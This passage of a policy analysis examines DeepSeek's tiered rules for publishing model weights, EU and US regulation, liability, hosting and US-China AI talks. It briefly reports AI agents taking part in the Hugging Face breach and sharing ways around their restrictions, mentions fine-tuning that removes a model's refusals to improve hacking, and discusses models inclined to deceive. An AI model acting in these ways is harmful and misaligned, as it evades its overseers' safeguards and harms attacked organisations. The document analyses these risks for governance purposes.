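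DeepSeek then compares the candidate model in each domain with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and the leading closed model. The result puts the candidate at one of three levels. The table combines the accounts in ChinaTechNews and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Level | The model's ability in a domain | What DeepSeek needs before it can publish the weights |
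|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A comparison with the red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without server filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A comparison with the red lines that shows a sufficient safety margin, a written internal record of it, and approval from the ethics committee |

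TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets a level for each domain rather than an overall ranking, so a model that trails the frontier in most subjects but matches the best closed model at hacking is L3 for hacking. This matters because open-weight models lag further behind in some domains than in others.

L3 is strict, but it still lets DeepSeek publish a model, even one that equals the best closed model, if the risk remaining after its precautions is far enough below a red line. 凤凰网科技 describes this as an exception to a general prohibition, which puts the burden of justifying a release on whoever wants to publish.

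The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek must also keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. When it publishes a model, it must state in the model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

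### What the tests may miss

Testing a model without server filters does not show everything an attacker could do with it, because the model still has its trained refusals. OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss to remove its refusals and improve its hacking, but DeepSeek's policy does not appear to require this. Without this step, DeepSeek could place a model at L1 because it refused to attempt an attack that a retrained copy would complete.

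The policy also covers a model's tendencies. 凤凰网科技 lists tests of what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and how well the safeguards work. A model that can deceive people but rarely tries is less dangerous than one that deceives them often. This distinction is useful for accidents, in which an ordinary user loses control of an unaltered model. But it gives little protection against deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can change the model's inclinations and keep its abilities.

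### The red lines

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The two organisations published the first version in July 2025.

In the first version, a developer can deploy a model as usual and keep monitoring it if it is below the yellow line, which serves as an early warning. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit who can use the model. Past the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The developer decides where a model stands by considering its abilities, who might misuse it or what else could go wrong, and the setting in which people will use it. The same abilities could therefore be acceptable in a monitored service but not in a file that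 anyone can alter.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this version to leading models in the summer of 2025 and found that none had passed a red line or reached the yellow line for hacking. It could not rule out that most of the models had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but they suggest that the red lines are for severe dangers and that a model can be quite useful to criminals without reaching one.

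DeepSeek uses the framework's categories but relies on expert judgement and has not given numerical limits, so its own red lines could differ from the framework's.

### Levels that move with other companies' models

To illustrate the levels with invented scores, suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 at hacking, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 65. The new model is L2. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 70 before DeepSeek publishes its own, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, even though the model itself is unchanged.

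The table adds a stronger model that scores 82, and a red line at 75.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Level | Comparison with red lines required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 | yes |
| A rival publishes a model scoring 70 | 70 | 80 | 65 | L1 | no |
| DeepSeek has a stronger model | 70 | 80 | 82 | L3 | yes |
| An American company launches a closed model scoring 95 | 70 | 95 | 82 | L2 | yes |
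| A rival publishes a model scoring 85 | 85 | 95 | 82 | L1 | no |

A closed model can thus loosen the rule for an open one, even if the closed model's developer protects it well. If DeepSeek counts closed models with restricted access, this would have happened in 2026. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have been L3 in April and L2 once Mythos 5 was out. Yet Mythos Preview's abilities had alarmed governments, and a later model does not make those abilities less harmful.

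Developers have good reason to take rivals' open-weight models into account, because those models reduce the marginal risk of another release. But comparing ability alone can miss other differences that affect risk. A model with a slightly lower score may be much cheaper to run or fit on far more computers. In the British tests, a full-length attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what it did with GLM-5.2. A cheap DeepSeek model could be L1 on ability and still enable many attacks that were too expensive with the stronger model.

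The levels also give DeepSeek a reason to wait when it has an L3 model. It could sell the model through its API until somebody else published a better one, then release the weights under the ordinary procedure. If rivals stayed as far behind closed models at hacking as Epoch estimated in October, the wait would last about half a year. That could be long enough for defenders to fix many of the flaws the model can find, but DeepSeek would still release the weights without having shown that this was safe.

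### What the red lines correct

Red lines solve part of this problem because they stay fixed when a competitor releases a model. In the fourth row of the table, the American launch lowers DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2, but DeepSeek still has to check the model against the red lines. The model scores 82, well past the line at 75, so the committee would have good reason to refuse to release it.

In the last row, the model is L1 and DeepSeek no longer has to make the comparison. The explicit barrier is gone because a rival has published a more dangerous model, so DeepSeek could publish a model past the red line after only an ordinary safety assessment. That assessment might still stop the release, and DeepSeek would know from the tests without server filters what the model could do.

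This gap would not matter if every developer followed the same policy honestly, because any model that raised the standard for open weights would have been compared with the red lines before release. But Moonshot apparently has no such rule, and one developer without a threshold can raise the standard, which lowers the level of everyone else's models. DeepSeek could close the gap by comparing every model with the red lines, including those at L1. This would take little extra work, since it already tests all its models in the same four domains.

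American policies contain similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. DeepSeek's levels, by contrast, change automatically, although the model card should later show why DeepSeek thought publication was acceptable.

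### How the policy would have treated earlier releases

If Moonshot had followed DeepSeek's policy in July 2026, Kimi K3 would have been L2 for hacking, because it was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but well behind the leading closed models. Moonshot would have had to compare it with the red lines, reduce the risk, consider a phased release and get a committee's approval. It might still have published the weights, but only after considering the test results, and it would have struggled to present safeguards that stopped none of the attacks as a serious attempt to reduce the risk.

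Going by Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 would also have been L2 in August on ExploitBench, where it was far ahead of Kimi K3 but behind Mythos 5. But it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known software flaws, so a committee that relied on CyberGym would have rated it L3. DeepSeek has not said which tests it will use or how it will combine them, and those choices could determine how strict the policy is.

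Another uncertainty is how DeepSeek will measure closed models. The British and American testers worked with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, but DeepSeek would normally have to use the public versions, which block many hacking requests. The closed models would then score too low, and DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner than it should. DeepSeek could avoid this problem by relying on the scores that American companies publish, but it would have to trust their methods.

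Open-weight models are half a year behind at hacking, so L2 will probably apply more often than L3. For now, that makes the conditions at L2 more important, though news coverage has concentrated on the stricter ones at L3. At L2, DeepSeek has to reduce the risk, but no minimum reduction is stated. It also has to consider a phased release, but doesn't have to carry one out.

### Who decides and who can check

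Because DeepSeek sets no numerical limits, "sufficient safety margin" can mean almost anything, which makes it easier for the company to approve a release it wants for commercial reasons. But fixed scores also have problems. A benchmark can become too easy within months, and a developer could train a model to score just under the limit while performing well in practice. A threshold that describes the danger would last longer than one based on a score. For example, DeepSeek could promise not to publish a model that lets someone without training break into a well-defended hospital network.

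The ethics committee is also inside the company. If each of the seven areas supplied one member, four of the seven votes would go to management, model development, product and operations, which all have reasons to want a successful release. Separating the evaluators from the release managers helps prevent anyone from rewriting inconvenient results, but the company's leaders could still overrule the evaluators. Outside shareholders are unlikely to enforce the policy either, because DeepSeek's founder controls the company.

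DeepSeek's policy lets the committee invite outside experts, but it does not give them the power to delay a release, which would be a stronger check. Their advice would be more useful if DeepSeek had to publish it, but the policy does not require DeepSeek to publish even its own analysis of an L3 model's safety margin.

Open weights make some checking easier, because outside researchers can compare DeepSeek's stated reasons with the model itself. If they found that DeepSeek had badly underestimated a danger, the company would be embarrassed and might become more careful, but the weights would already be public. DeepSeek could allow this check before release by giving a few evaluators the weights a month early.

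DeepSeek's policy is still unusually specific for the industry. It requires separate approval for releasing weights, tests without server filters, and a public reason for each release. Most safety frameworks were developed for closed models, whose developers can respond to a bad test result by adding filters. OpenAI ran a more demanding test on gpt-oss than the one DeepSeek describes, but only for that release. Meta's February 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that gave significant help with a catastrophic attack. That rule covers weights, but the framework doesn't set out how to test them.

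The policy has not visibly stopped or delayed anything. DeepSeek wrote it after publishing V4-Pro, and will first have to choose between the policy and its commercial interest when it has a model that beats every other open-weight model in one of the four domains. If DeepSeek withholds that model's weights and sells access through its API, its motive will be unclear, since Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max, probably for money. A published result showing that the model had come too close to a red line would be much better evidence that the threshold works.

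## Outside pressure on developers to withhold weights

DeepSeek's leaders can change or ignore the company's own release policy, but not the decisions of a regulator, a court, a cloud company or a foreign government. In the release calculation, a government penalty lowers s, a lawsuit raises χ, and the loss of a hosting partner lowers π.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts most free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, but these duties don't prohibit publishing the weights.

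A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-32B, the total is

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^25

That is about twice the European limit and a fifth of the limit in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026.

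| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | more than 10^25 | more than 10^26 |
| Main duties | test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | publish a safety framework and follow it (companies with revenue above $500 million), report serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
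| Can the regulator order a withdrawal? | yes | no |

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, including as a free public download. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. It can try to avoid these requirements by excluding Europe in its licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. People in Europe can still download the weights if they ignore the licence.

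The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published Kimi K3. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined an open-weight developer. A fine of €15 million would be small next to the cost of training a leading model, and the Commission would have trouble collecting it from a company with no assets in Europe. Its strongest power is to order a developer to withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before they publish, so the order would probably come after people had downloaded the weights.

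The Act may still have influenced DeepSeek. The company's December policy uses the term "systemic risk", and its four risk domains match those developers must assess under the EU's code of practice, except that the code also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The Chinese framework that DeepSeek cites covers similar risks, so the match is weak evidence by itself. But a company that wants European business customers has a reason to have such a policy to show them, even if it never expects a fine.

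### American measures

American measures against Chinese models have mostly restricted who may use them. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The government published the order only on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

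The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) points out that these will be hard to find. A supplier can adapt a DeepSeek model, rename it and put it inside a larger product, and the agency that buys the product may never know. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes that Microsoft was already offering R1 to its cloud customers.

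A wider ban would meet the same difficulty. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed making it illegal to import Chinese AI technology, but the proposal has not become law. It could have stopped American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, because those companies advertise which models they host. It could hardly have stopped a programmer from downloading a file, and it would not have applied to a criminal in another country. The trade blacklist that Bessent considered for Moonshot usually restricts what American companies can sell to a firm, so it would not remove the firm's models from American computers either.

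The DeepSeek order applies whether the company's models are open or closed, so it gives DeepSeek no reason to withhold weights. Such bans could encourage a company to publish, because foreign customers who distrust it are more likely to give up its hosted service than a model they can run themselves. If such distrust cuts the developer's income in the worked example by 15 when it stays closed and by 5 when it publishes, publishing earns 95, compared with 65 for staying closed, and the limit on χ rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

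SB 53 applies to dangerous models from any country, but it doesn't prohibit any release. Its most useful provision lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If training Amazon's Ergo took enough computing for this provision to apply, Amazon's promise not to deploy a dangerous model without appropriate safeguards would have some legal force. A Chinese developer would probably not be covered for now if its training runs were about the size estimated for Qwen3.8-Max.

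Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed that outsiders test models before release. As Clark describes the proposal, leading laboratories would give models to an American standards body up to 30 days before launch, voluntarily at first and later perhaps by law. Before release is the right time to test open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model as a service. But an American body could not make Moonshot wait the full 30 days unless the company had something to lose in the United States, such as its share of American cloud revenue.

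### Liability and insurance

A victim who sued the developer would have to trace the attack to a particular model, show that the attack would have failed without it, and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for a stranger's crime.

As an invented example, suppose an attack does $10 billion of damage, the victims have a 5% chance of clearing all these hurdles, and the developer has $3 billion. The developer's expected payment is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million. That is 1.5% of the damage, so liability adds only 0.015 to χ, too little to stop a release in the starting case of the worked example, where the limit is 0.04.

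Compulsory insurance would help because it removes the cap set by the company's own wealth. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would expect to pay $500 million and would charge at least that much. Liability would then add 0.05 to χ, and the developer would keep the model closed. But once a rival had published an equivalent model, the limit would be 0.20 and the developer would publish anyway. An insurer could also demand tests before covering a release. But few insurers seem keen to take on the risk. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

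Legislators have also been cautious about making developers liable. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, and the later SB 53 left that power out. The EU dropped a planned law on AI liability in 2025. Its revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that publishes weights to win cloud customers might not qualify for the exemption. But only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company whose network was attacked could not. A court also might not consider a model defective for doing what an attacker asked.

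### Hosting sites and clouds

Hugging Face can delete a model's page within minutes, without a trial or a new law, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. Someone publicly posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta had given them to approved researchers, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. Alibaba also runs its own large hosting site, ModelScope, which an American campaign against Chinese models would not reach.

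Pressure on one site can move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after payment companies pressed it to. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Cloud providers matter more for the largest models, because very few people own computers that can run Kimi K3. A provider can check who its customers are, watch for attacks and cut off abusers, which restores some of the safeguards lost when a developer releases the weights. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model that lets it act by itself. A provider that also runs this software can limit what the model can reach. But an attacker can rent bare machines and install a model privately, and this gets easier as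 smaller models such as GLM-5.3 become better at hacking.

Large cloud providers could put pressure on developers before a release. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google refused to host any frontier model whose developer had not published safety tests, Moonshot would lose much of the licence income it hopes for. None of them seems to have set such a condition. A provider that did so alone would lose customers to the others, and Amazon would also be applying the rule to a competitor of Ergo.

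Hugging Face is even less likely to take the lead. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended open models at the UN Security Council in September. He cited his team's trouble with closed models during the breach and said that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan warned at the same meeting that safety measures should not become a way to deny countries technology.

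These are strong objections to restricting all open models, but weaker ones to delaying a few. Hugging Face's investigators needed a capable model that would not refuse their requests, and a closed developer could give vetted defenders a model that refuses less often. Programmes offering such access would have to improve first, since Foerster says academics who study attacks find it much harder to get than those who study defence.

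### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all the leading open-weight developers at once. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed to have something like this in mind in May 2026. He said the planned talks were meant to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", in an interview quoted in Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent* (2026). Publishing the weights gives them to every non-state actor with enough computing power to run them.

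The agenda had changed by September. Asia Times (2026) expected the summit to focus on the risks of frontier models and on intellectual property. Washington also wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not up for discussion.

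Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue that week. The terms described by ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) do not mention open weights. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House did not define an "incident". Trump had posted before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said afterwards that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

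An alert channel helps governments respond to an attack and avoid mistaking an accident for one, but it can do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

Bessent's plans for the November round were more relevant, because he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list this topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later nobody had said who would staff the alert channel or what should happen after a warning. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still proposing in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before release.

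Progress may be slow. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust, competition and American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology among the obstacles. Bessent said in May that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, Chinese progress makes Washington less willing to negotiate a limit on open weights, even as it makes that limit more urgent.

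### How the two governments could check a limit

A promise not to publish certain models is unusually easy to check, because a rival's experts can download and test a published model the same day. A government that secretly trains a model leaves few traces abroad. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for systems that let governments verify each other's AI commitments. A limit on publication would be a comparatively simple place to start.

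It is harder to establish before release that a model is below the limit. The developer could give the model to testers in both countries, who would run an agreed set of tests and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so anyone could later confirm that the published model is the one the testers approved. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than in most arms control, because the developer intends to publish the file anyway. The testers would have more to hide, since their best hacking tests would reveal to the other country what they know about attacks.

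Three kinds of evasion would remain. Someone could post a withheld model anonymously, and its developer could call it theft. A small company could retrain an approved model until it passed the limit. Or a third-country developer such as Mistral could publish a comparable model without having signed anything.

Detection also comes too late to undo a violation, so the agreement would have to deter one. In the earlier example of two rival countries, a country that published alone got 10, and each got −25 once both had published. Suppose the cheater enjoys the first result for a fraction f of the period that matters and the second for the rest. Cheating pays only if

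10f − 25(1 − f) > 0

which means f must be above about 0.71. A country that expected its rival to answer within a few months would therefore keep the agreement. The rival can answer that quickly only if it already has an equivalent model in reserve, and the punishment consists of putting a second dangerous model online. A trade penalty would be a safer threat.

### What a serious incident might change

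In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented one of the first attacks to use an open-weight model. Malware sent to government officials used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, through Hugging Face's hosted service, to write the commands it ran on infected machines. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. Within a week of the report, Alibaba published a stronger coding model. The model in the attack had done work that a human could easily have done, so the case gave nobody much reason to change policy.

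The developer of a closed model has more ways to respond to misuse. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities, which it could do because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Investigators found the Qwen model only because the malware contacted an outside host. If the attackers had run the model on their own machine, probably nobody would have known which one they used. Investigators may therefore never trace the first serious attack with an open-weight model to the model's developer.

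The most alarming incidents of 2026 involved closed models. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and that others had earlier used an abandoned German website to share ways around their restrictions. Neither case involved a Chinese model. Delangue cited the breach in support of open models, while Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for shared rules on AI. An attack with an open-weight model would probably produce a similar argument unless the model's contribution was very clear.

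Governments' reaction to Mythos Preview shows how they respond to a capability that frightens them before it has caused a disaster. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch their systems and planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. It also consulted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Washington later briefly cut off foreign users of Fable 5, which it could not do with GLM-5.3.

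A disaster would make stronger measures possible. If investigators traced a long hospital shutdown to a particular open-weight model, cloud providers would probably stop hosting it within days, and legislators would find it much easier to require tests before release or make developers carry insurance. If the developer were Chinese, Beijing would have to choose between defending it and restricting the next model. But new restrictions would protect people only from later models, and only if those were more dangerous than the one that caused the disaster.
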